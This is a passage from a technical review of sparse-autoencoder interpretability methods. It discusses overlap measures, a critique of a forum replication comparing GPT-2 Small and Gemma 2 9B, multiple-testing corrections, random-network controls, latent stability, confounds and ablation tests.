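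Overlap also does not show whether the shared latents carry the information of interest, since they might respond to names, numbers or punctuation that translation leaves unchanged. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* tested this more directly for concepts such as grammatical number, gender and tense. Switching off only the latents shared across languages reduced a classifier's performance to near chance in every language tested, which shows that the classifier depended on them. A Jaccard index could not have shown this.

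### Why overlap is not evidence of encoding

A researcher can calculate the overlap between two sets of units even if the network encodes neither concept. Suppose we pick two random groups of 100 texts, X and Y, and compare each with its own random contrast texts. If we take the 100 most selective units for each group from a layer of 10,000, we will always get two full sets. If noise determines which units rank highest, the sets will share about one unit and have a Jaccard index of about 0.005. It would then look as if the network used separate units for two concepts, when X and Y are only random groups of texts.

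Repeating the search with new texts would expose this mistake, because the new set for X would share almost no units with the old one. Fedzechkina and colleagues, by contrast, got a Jaccard index of about 0.8 when they repeated their searches. But even a stable set shows only that the units respond to something the texts have in common, which might be that most of them are café reviews.

Low overlap between two real concepts is also ambiguous because the amount of overlap depends on the SAE. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Suppose coffee and tea each activate 10 latents in a small SAE and share 6 of them, including one each for hot drinks, cups and cafés. The Jaccard index is 6/14, or 0.43. If a larger SAE splits each of those three latents into a coffee version and a tea version, the index falls to 3/17, or 0.18, although the model's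 activations have not changed.

Sets from two different SAEs are harder to compare, because their latents may not correspond even if both SAEs were trained on the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them when trained with different random seeds.

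## When the measures disagree: matched texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

Different measures can seem to support opposite conclusions about the same activations. "A black box made less opaque", a small 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, is a useful example because it applies almost all of the measures above to one set of texts. It examines whether SAE latents respond to a text's surface form, which the posts call syntax, or to its meaning. The series is an educational replication of earlier research and does not claim new findings.

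### The design

For *a black box made less opaque part 2*, the author used a language model to help write 241 matched sets of texts on seven topics. Each set expresses the same idea in two or three forms. For example, one set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight", and another contains a social media post with emojis, the same post without them, and a version in standard English. The sets contain 688 texts in 20 groups, one for each combination of topic and form, with about 34 texts per group.

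Part 2 covered only GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Part 3, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, added Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about 70 times as many. The author used existing SAEs at four layers of each model.

To find "specialist" latents for a group, the author gave each latent a score:

specialist score = texts in the group on which it fires − texts on other topics on which it fires

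A latent counts as firing if its activation is at least 5.0. The second count leaves out other forms of the same topic, so it doesn't penalize a latent that responds to simple arithmetic in every form.

In an early version of part 1, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, processing mistakes hid almost all of these specialist latents. The author averaged the model's activations over each text before running the SAE, and included the blank tokens that pad short texts. After the author removed the padding and ran the SAE on each token before averaging, all seven categories of text had a specialist at every layer tested.

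### Opposite answers from the same activations

Part 3 reports these results:

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the top specialists for two forms of a topic | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of forms with no specialist in common | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Overlap of the 20 most active latents for two forms of a topic | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| Share of latents active on a text | about 1% | about 7–38% |
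| Cosine between forms of the same topic | 0.503 | 0.825 |
| Cosine between different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |

The author concludes from the low Jaccard indices that specialists detect form, and from the cosines that the full set of latents groups texts by meaning. Part 2 suggests a "two-tier" structure as a possible explanation, in which a few strongly active latents detect surface markers and thousands of weaker ones together represent meaning.

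The two results are compatible, because the Jaccard index here uses only five latents per group and the cosine uses all of them. Suppose symbolic and verbal arithmetic each activate a different specialist at a strength of 10, and both activate the same 400 other latents at a strength of 1. The specialist lists don't overlap, so their Jaccard index is 0. The dot product of the two vectors is 400 and each has a squared length of 500, so their cosine is 0.8. If legal texts activate a third specialist at 10 and 400 weaker latents at 1, but share only 100 of the weaker ones with arithmetic, their cosine with either kind of arithmetic is 0.2.

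In this example, 300 latents respond to arithmetic in both forms and not to legal texts. None can count as a specialist, because their activation of 1 is below the threshold of 5.0. The two tiers could therefore partly reflect the choice of threshold.

The most active latents don't fit clearly into either tier. In GPT-2, a Jaccard index of 0.151 between lists of five means two forms share roughly 20–25% of their specialists, close to the 18.9% overlap among the 20 most active latents. In Gemma, but not in GPT-2, the most active latents are shared much more often than the specialists.

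### Do the specialists detect form?

The author compares the Jaccard indices with 1, the value expected if specialists detected meaning perfectly. However, the indices are far above chance. Two random sets of five from GPT-2's 24,576 latents share about 0.001 latents on average, which gives an expected Jaccard index of about 0.0001. The observed index of 0.151 is more than a thousand times higher, and 13 of the 19 pairs of forms share at least one specialist.

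Overlap between different topics can't serve as a baseline here, because each topic's texts count against the other's specialists, so no latent can have a positive score for groups from two different topics.

A Jaccard index of 1 is also an unrealistic ceiling, because new texts in the same form would probably change some of the top five. If the lists from two halves of one group had an index of only 0.3, a value of 0.151 between forms would be much weaker evidence for form detectors.

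Latents that ignore form completely could produce the observed result. Suppose 20 latents respond to simple arithmetic in every form and have nearly equal scores. Small differences between texts would then determine which five rank highest for each form. Two random sets of five from these 20 have an average Jaccard index of about 0.15. The specialists for different forms would have similar scores but be mostly different latents, which is the pattern the author considers the clearest evidence for form detection.

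Inspecting the specialists directly gives better evidence. In the early version of part 1, one "maths" specialist fired mainly on operators such as "+" and "=", and a "Python" specialist fired on closing brackets, colons and keywords. In part 2, specialists from the original texts responded little to most of the new ones, except those with distinctive symbols such as emojis or mathematical operators. So at least some specialists detect form. Measuring each specialist's hit rate on the other forms of its topic would show how many. A latent that fires on "8-3" but not on "Eight minus three" is specific to a form, whatever its rank on the other list.

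### How the score and threshold choose the latents

The specialist score subtracts raw counts from groups of very different sizes. A typical group has about 34 texts and its contrast set has about 585. Here are two invented latents:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Specialist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent K | 34 of 34 (100%) | 35 of 585 (6%) | −1 |
| Latent L | 5 of 34 (15%) | 0 of 585 (0%) | 5 |

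Latent L has the higher score, although it misses 85% of the texts. Subtracting rates instead of counts would give 0.94 for latent K and 0.15 for latent L.

This could favour form detectors. A latent for quantities might also fire on Python code and formal texts about statistics, and so lose many points, whereas a latent for a particular emoji would rarely fire outside its group. The problem would be worse if the contrast set for simple maths included complex maths, as the author's general rule implies. A latent for maths in general would then gain about 34 points and lose about 100. However, the same post defines Cohen's d using "all non-Math texts" as the contrast set, so it is unclear which version the author used.

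The threshold of 5.0 can be stricter in one layer than in another. The author calls it somewhat arbitrary, but doubts that it matters because it is the same for every latent and category. However, the strongest activation in the part 1 texts was about 13 at layer 6 of GPT-2 and 37 at layer 11, so 5.0 was 38% of the maximum at layer 6 and 14% at layer 11. Later layers may appear to have better specialists partly for this reason.

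Comparing models makes this worse. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the SAEs used here for Gemma and reports that the sizes of raw activation vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and parts of the model. The SAEs work on these raw vectors, and a longer vector generally needs larger latent activations to reconstruct it. A separate threshold for each latent, such as a fixed share of its maximum on ordinary text, would make the comparison fairer.

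### A property of the SAE or of the model?

Even if most specialists detect form, this may be due to how the SAE was trained. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard SAEs favour details of individual tokens because they treat each token separately. The team trained an SAE in which a fifth of the latents had to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. Its latents predicted the subject of exam questions considerably better than those of standard SAEs, with little or no loss in predicting parts of speech. The model's activations therefore contained information about subject that standard SAEs captured less fully.

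*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common meaning-related latents are by sampling 1,000 latents from each of several SAEs for the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. A latent passed if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept and no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, explained its firing. In a standard SAE, 17.2% of latents passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Because the model was the same, a finding that most latents detect form may reflect how the SAE was trained rather than the model itself.

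### Do the cosines show grouping by meaning?

The higher cosines within topics show that groups on the same topic have something in common. But the design can't show whether meaning matters more than form, because most forms occur in only one topic. The 20 groups make 190 pairs, of which 19 share a topic. Of the 171 that don't, all but three also differ in form. Those three match the symbolic, verbal and prose versions of simple maths with the same versions of complex maths.

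A fairer design would cross topic and form. The author could write about coffee, tax and football, each in French, legal English and emoji-filled posts, then check whether two texts about coffee in different forms are more alike than two French texts on different topics.

Several of the "topics" are partly forms, such as formal English, conversational English, social media posts and non-English text. French, German and Spanish greetings count as three forms of one topic, so a latent that responds to any non-English text would raise the cosine within that topic without representing what the greetings mean.

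Shared words are another explanation. "I'm planning a trip to Japan" and "He's planning a trip to Japan" differ by one word, and many other matched texts are almost as close in wording. Part 2 also compares whole groups, so its cosines don't use the matching between individual texts. A stricter test would check whether "8-3" is more similar to "Eight minus three" than to "Five times three".

Averaging over a text also favours its topic, which its tokens often share, by weakening whatever changes from token to token. When Bhalla and colleagues plotted a standard SAE's latent activations for individual tokens, the tokens clustered strongly by part of speech and only slightly by subject. The same SAE could therefore appear to group tokens by form and whole texts by topic.

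### Is Gemma's grouping stronger?

Part 3's summary table gives the cosines above, but its main text gives 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2, and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma. The table is more likely to be right, at least for GPT-2, because part 2 reported 0.50 and 0.14 for that model.

Cosines are higher within topics in both versions, but the choice affects the comparison between models. Gemma's cosines are high even between unrelated topics, so the gaps need the earlier correction for a shared offset, which divides each one by one minus the cosine between topics:

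| Source of the cosines | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Main text | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With the table's figures, the two models group texts by topic about equally. With the main text's figures, Gemma's grouping is much stronger.

The author argues that Gemma's is stronger, citing a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Two directions account for 52.5% of the variance in Gemma and 12.8% in GPT-2. But these figures measure how concentrated the variation is, not how much of it topic explains. A few latents with very large activations could produce the higher figure even if they were unrelated to topic.

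Gemma's denser activity probably explains much of its higher overlap and cosines. If two texts each activated a random 38% of latents, the Jaccard index of the two sets would be about 0.23, compared with 0.005 at 1%. The top-20 overlap of 60.3% has no baseline from unrelated topics to compare it with, so much of it could come from latents that fire on nearly any text.

The 38% density is suspiciously high. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents, lists one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B with 16,384 latents, of which 130 are active on an average token. At that rate, a 10-token text could activate at most 1,300 latents, or 8%. Reaching 38% would take at least 48 tokens that share no active latents, but most of the example texts are much shorter. The 38% figure comes from later layers, whose SAEs may have more active latents per token.

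Two details of the set-up could also inflate the count. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the marker that opens each text from their SAEs' training data, so including it in the analysis could give misleading activations. They trained the SAEs on the model's running total after each layer, but part 3 describes removing latents from the total before the layer. If the author also read Gemma's activations there, the SAEs received vectors from the wrong place. Both details should be checked before the density is attributed to Gemma's size.

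The author ranked the 20 groups by active count in each model and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings. The author takes this as evidence that form determines how many latents are active. But text length could also explain the correlation, because both models received the same texts and longer texts tend to activate more latents. Each group also combines a topic with a form, so the ranking can't separate their effects.

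### What happened when the author removed specialists

Part 3 tests whether the models use the specialists by setting one latent's activation to zero at a time and rerunning the model on prompts such as "Madrid es la capital de" ("Madrid is the capital of"). It reports an effect on the output in 7 of 44 combinations of form and layer for GPT-2 and 6 of 44 for Gemma.

Removing a German specialist at layer 10 of GPT-2 changed the most likely next token on about 58% of prompts, and removing a Spanish specialist at layer 37 of Gemma changed it on about 91%. Each language had only 12 prompts, so these percentages correspond to about 7 and 11 prompts. They are the highest of 44 results for each model, so they probably overstate the effect on new prompts.

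The controls were random latents and specialists from other topics. In GPT-2, only about 1% of latents are active on a text, so a random latent is usually at zero and removing it changes nothing. A better control would be a latent that is about as active as the specialist on the same prompt.

We also can't tell from the share of changed predictions whether a latent represents form or meaning. Removing the Spanish specialist could change "España" to "Spain", the right country in the wrong language, or to "Francia", the wrong country in the right language, and either would count as one changed prediction.

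Removing specialists for formal English changed almost no predictions at any layer. But many of the prompts test facts, such as George Washington's year of birth, that are the same in formal and casual English, so the model may still use formality to predict other text. A better test would use prompts whose next word depends on the level of formality.

### The strongest claim for each pattern

The table assumes that each result holds on new texts.

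| Pattern of results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A unit has a high hit rate on every form of a topic and a low false-alarm rate on other topics | The unit detects the topic or something else its forms share |
| A unit has a high hit rate on one form of a topic and rarely fires on the others | The unit detects that form, possibly only within that topic |
| The most selective units differ between forms, but each one fires on all the forms | Several units detect the topic, and the short lists hide this |
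| The most selective units differ between forms, and cosines are higher within topics than between them | The top-ranked units vary with form, while the whole vectors share something related to topic |
| The most active units overlap as much between unrelated topics as within a topic | Many of these units respond to text in general |
| One topic has a higher active count than another for texts of equal length | The response to that topic involves more units |
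| Removing a unit changes the output much more than removing equally active units | The model uses the unit on those prompts, though its meaning may still be unclear |

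## Telling a real result from chance and from a confound

A researcher who searches enough latents will find some that seem to match any concept. Suppose an SAE has 24,576 latents, like those for GPT-2 Small, and each one fires independently on 20% of texts. Each latent has a 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 chance of firing on all five texts in a set about coffee, so we should expect about 8 latents to do so by chance. If each latent fires on 10% of texts, the expected number falls to about 0.25, but there is still a 22% chance that at least one latent fires on all five.

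An average firing rate can understate how many latents will pass by chance. If half of the latents fire on 20% of texts and the rest never fire, the average is 10%, but about 4 latents are still expected to fire on all five coffee texts by chance. If every latent fires on 20% of texts, the expected number is about 8 when the five texts are varied. If the five texts were identical, about 4,900 latents would pass, because every latent that fired on one would fire on all of them. Using ten varied texts instead of five lowers the expected number from 8 to 0.0025.

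### Choosing and scoring a unit on the same texts

The 8 lucky latents have a hit rate of 100% on the five texts that the researcher used to find them, but only 20% on new texts. Latents that do respond to the concept also get inflated scores. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on half of all coffee texts. If the researcher tests them on 20 coffee texts and picks the best one, that latent will probably have fired on about 17 of the texts, a hit rate of 85%. On new texts, its hit rate will be about 50%.

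The remedy is to score the chosen unit on held-out texts, set aside before the search. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to match latents with concepts and 20% to test the matches. Passages from the same document should go in the same set, because they share vocabulary and formatting. A researcher who scores 50 latents on the held-out texts and reports only the best has searched again, and needs another set of texts to score that latent.

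### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 24,576 latents, the cut-off is about 0.000002. With nine coffee texts, a latent that fires on 20% of texts would have to fire on all nine to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those the researcher keeps. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1·k/24,576, and keeps the first k latents. To keep 100 latents, the 100th p-value must be at most 0.0004, about 200 times the Bonferroni cut-off. About 10 of those 100 may be false.

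Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the same rate with "knockoffs". A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label. The method keeps the latents that predict the label clearly better than their copies do. Of 512 frequently active latents in the small language model Pythia-70M, it kept 129 for predicting whether a text was positive or negative. Failing the test only means that the evidence was too weak, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. Control of the rate relies on approximating the latents with a bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly because most of their values are zero.

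Shuffling the labels avoids that assumption. The researcher randomly reassigns the "coffee" labels, repeats the whole search and records the highest score any latent gets. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the largest difference in a latent's average activation between two groups of texts was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p was below 0.005. Because each shuffle includes the search, this test needs no further correction for the number of latents.

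A shuffle test can't give a very low p-value when the data set is very small. With five coffee texts and five others, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below about 0.004.

### What each control can reveal

Several explanations other than luck can produce a high score, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The match between firing and labels is luck |
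| Held-out texts | The score is high only on the texts used to choose the unit |
| Random directions | Many directions in the layer would score as well |
| Randomly initialised network | The result comes from the text or the architecture, not from training |
| Repeated SAE training | The latent depends on the SAE's random starting values |

A random direction can happen to point partly towards a concept, and it will then keep detecting that concept on new texts. Testing on held-out texts therefore doesn't replace a comparison with random directions. A researcher who picked the best of 24,576 latents should compare that latent with the best of 24,576 random directions, not with an average one.

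Controls can also show whether a test wrongly accepts meaningless units. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* accepts a latent's label if the concept is more than four times as common where the latent fires as it is overall. This rule rejected all 16 meaningless units in the study, which included random directions and scrambled latents, but with so few units the true error rate could still be as high as 17%. A separate test, which removed each latent and measured the effect on the model's predictions, supported the labels of only 45% of the most strongly matched latents, against 0.5% of comparable control latents. The rule therefore finds something real, but less than the labels imply.

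### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of brain locations tested, found apparent activity related to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because its methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives.

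The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. Those correlations would not be significant after a correction for multiple tests. But a linear classifier could also predict the sentiment better than chance, and that result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives different words different activations. A classifier can therefore learn which activations go with "awful" and which with "wonderful".

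Random guessing is therefore too easy a baseline. The paper proposes running the same analysis on B networks with random weights and calculating:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing on sentiment, but none was significantly better than a set of 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The layers that weren't may still contain the information, but the evidence that training made it easier to read is weak.

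Randomising only part of a network tests what training that part contributes. In a test on the locations of named places, researchers kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training them helped, but much of the apparent "world map" was already in the embeddings.

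The paper argues that such tests take little compute, since nobody has to retrain the language model and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. That is true for one test of a simple classifier, but with a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers, the researcher would need at least 239 random networks. SAEs take much more compute, because the researcher has to train a separate one for each random network. In one recent study of Gemma 2 2B, each SAE took 12 hours of GPU time. At that rate, 20 of them would take 240 hours.

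### Random networks and random SAEs

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to predict where that latent fired. Each latent's score measured how accurate those predictions were. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. Latents can apparently look interpretable as long as the network represents the same token consistently.

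Latents in random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks covered more varied tokens in later layers. A good score for a latent that fires only on the word "coffee" is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. The evidence would be better if the latent also fired on "flat white" and "espresso".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose directions or firing patterns were kept random or nearly random.

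| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from latents' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of classifiers using one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because they come mostly from a version whose directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the "random" SAE could still learn a lot.

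SAEs with completely fixed random directions did worse on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on changing facts. But in one comparison, their best single latents classified concepts as accurately as an ordinary SAE's, at 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, some random directions will be useful for almost any common concept. Finding one good latent for coffee is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has learned the model's own concepts.

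Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. With realistic differences in how often each direction occurred, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of them, mainly the most common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs don't work.

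### Whether a latent returns when the SAE is retrained

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

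This is much better than the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs with 131,000 latents. The matching rule doesn't explain the gap, because one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches. The SAEs here were much smaller, with 16,384 latents, and were trained on a different model.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8%. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable latents, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but latents could still get high interpretability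 scores, so retraining reveals a problem that can't be seen from those scores.

An unstable latent may be a mixture of several directions from another SAE rather than noise. Such a mixture can have a low cosine with each of those directions and so count as new. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different SAEs occupied much the same regions of activation space, as this explanation predicts.

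A latent may also be missing from another SAE because that SAE was too small. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that activation vectors are sums of a few "atomic" directions from a large fixed set. Under certain assumptions, they prove that an SAE will recover the atoms that are common enough in its training data, and that larger SAEs will recover the same ones plus rarer ones. The theory makes predictions that could fail:

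- Larger SAEs should keep many of the latents found in smaller ones.
- SAEs trained on different data should share latents for concepts common in both.
- A general latent that splits into specific ones as SAEs grow should return in still larger SAEs, alongside the specific ones.

The team tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. There was also some support for the third prediction. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAEs grew, then recovered in the largest ones. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents per text, so it may have occurred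 because they had been allowed too few.

These results are encouraging for the theory, but they don't yet show that atoms exist inside ordinary language models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would show how much of the stability comes from the text itself.

### Confounds that survive every test of chance

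A latent can have the wrong label even if it outperforms shuffled labels, replicates on new texts and appears in every SAE. If most coffee texts mention cafés, a café latent labelled "coffee" will pass all of these tests, because its association with coffee is real. Adding more texts of the same kind will lower the p-value without correcting the label. "The Dead Salmons" calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, and considers it more serious than errors due to chance.

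Text length is an easy confound to miss. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 45% of 60-token texts but only 26% of 30-token texts. If the coffee texts are the longer ones, the latent's association with coffee will be highly significant in a large sample, even though the latent fires at random. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, therefore compared only prompts with the same task, answer and number of tokens. When they pooled the prompts instead, differences between these groups accounted for most of the typical classifier's weight.

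Matched pairs control for many confounds. The researcher writes two versions of each text that differ only in the concept, such as "She ordered a flat white" and "She ordered a lemonade", and checks which version activates the unit more. If the coffee version activates it more in 17 of 20 pairs, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.1%. Any shuffling of labels should be done within pairs, so that the comparison stays matched.

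Keywords need a separate check, because the coffee version of a pair will often contain the word "coffee". The researcher can vary the word and the topic independently:

| | Contains "coffee" | Does not contain "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| About the drink | The coffee was too bitter. | She ordered a flat white. |
| Not about the drink | He painted the coffee table green. | The court adjourned until Monday. |

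A unit that detects the word fires on both sentences in the left column, while a unit that detects the drink fires on both in the top row. Most data sets consist almost entirely of sentences like those in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the two units behave identically.

### Trying to prove "reasoning" latents wrong

Ma and colleagues applied this logic to latents that seemed to represent reasoning. The 45–90% of candidates that responded to inserted words include some with only small effects. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and data set, 23–66% of candidates showed a large effect (Cohen's d of at least 0.8).

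The researchers then looked for counterexamples for 248 of the candidate latents that had not responded to inserted words. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each latent detected and to write two kinds of test text. The first kind contained no reasoning but matched the hypothesis, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to more than half of the latent's maximum. The second kind rephrased real reasoning without changing its meaning, and counted if the activation stayed below 5% of the maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

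The SAE's sparsity penalty may help explain this. Suppose reasoning text always adds 1 along a "wait" direction, plus variation of total length about 1 spread over 100 other directions, or about 0.1 in each. With a penalty of 0.5, the best sparse code subtracts 0.25 from the size of every value and sets anything smaller than 0.25 to zero. The "wait" signal drops only from 1 to 0.75, but the code loses nearly everything else about the reasoning, since by the paper's theorem at most 1.4% of the variation's squared length remains.

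The experiment is strong evidence against calling these particular latents "reasoning features", but weaker evidence that no such latents exist, because the test is strict. Even a good coffee latent misses words like "ristretto", and a determined search might find enough counterexamples to reject it too. Running the same procedure on latents with well-established meanings would show how often it wrongly rejects them. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, none of which would pass the test alone.

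### Designing a confound out of the data

Sometimes a researcher can choose inputs for which the confound cannot produce a result. Suppose that in every video used to test a model, a ball starts on the left and speeds up as it moves right. A unit that responds only to balls on the right will then appear to detect speed.

Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, avoided this with 3,000 artificial videos of a white ball on a grey background. They spread the starting positions evenly over an area larger than the screen. Across all the videos, the ball was therefore equally likely to be at any visible position in every frame. For any given pattern of motion over T frames, a unit's average covariance with speed is:

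(1/T) · Σ (average activation in frame t) × (speed in frame t − average speed)

If a unit depends only on the ball's current position, its average activation is the same in every frame. The differences from the average speed add up to zero, so the covariance is zero. A covariance clearly different from zero means the unit depends on something else, such as the ball's position in other frames.

The researchers tested covariance with speed, acceleration and three other measures of motion in each model's final layer.

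| Model | Dimensions flagged | SAE latents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned to recognise actions | 92.1% | 1.77% |
| VideoMAE | 70.3% | 2.80% |
| TimeSformer | 55.5% | 0.21% |
| V-JEPA2 | 28.7% | 0.76% |

The test flagged none of the dimensions of DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately and so cannot represent motion. The test can still produce false flags by chance, up to 0.25 per model on average, because the Bonferroni correction covered the number of units but not the five measures of motion.

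The high percentages do not mean that most dimensions mainly represent motion, because in artificial data the test flagged all 20 directions in which motion made up only 0.006% of the squared length. The test also can't identify which aspect of motion a unit responds to. A video model with random weights might pass too, since its attention layers would still mix information from different frames. The test rules out position as the whole explanation, but other controls are needed to show that the model learned to represent motion.

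A flag also doesn't show that the model relies on the unit. Erasing the directions of the flagged SAE latents impaired the fine-tuned VideoMAE's action recognition more than erasing those of unflagged latents. For V-JEPA2, erasing the unflagged directions impaired it more.

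## Testing whether the model uses what was found

Suppose two networks are identical up to and including the layer that contains unit A, but in the second network all of unit A's outgoing weights are zero. Unit A has the same activations in both networks, so its hit rate, correlation with coffee and cosine similarities are the same. In the second network, however, it can't affect the output. No measure of the layer's activity can distinguish the two cases. To test the functional requirement from the first section, a researcher has to change unit A's activation and see whether the output changes.

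### Ablation, steering and swapping

In the first section, the activation vector (2, 0, 1) had a projection of 2.0 onto the direction u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A researcher can change that projection in three ways, then run the later layers on the altered vector:

- **Ablation** removes the component along the direction. Subtracting 2.0·u gives (0.8, 0, −0.6), whose projection is 0. For a single neuron, this means setting its activation to zero. Some researchers use the unit's average activation instead of zero.
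- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction. Adding 3·u gives (3.8, 0, 3.4), whose projection is 5.
- **Component swapping**, a form of activation patching, replaces the projection with its value on a paired input that differs only in the concept. If that value is 0.5, the new vector is (1.1, 0, −0.2).

If the neurons in this layer can't have negative activations, the ablation and the swap both created vectors that no text could produce. Later layers may respond to these vectors differently than to ordinary ones.

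| Intervention | If the output changes as predicted | If the output does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depends on this component for these inputs | The model ignores the component, or other units carry the same information |
| Steering | Later layers can respond to the direction | Later layers ignore the direction, or the push was too weak |
| Swapping | The direction carries a difference that can affect the output | The relevant difference lies elsewhere, or the inputs also differ in other ways |

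Redundancy is the main reason to be careful with null results. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 on coffee texts and 0 on others, and a later neuron detects coffee when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays the same. Someone who ablated units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would stop the network from detecting coffee. Testing groups of units can reveal this, but a layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs to test.

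The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation harmed an image network more than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that a unit that rarely fires is normally at zero but may almost never take its average value.

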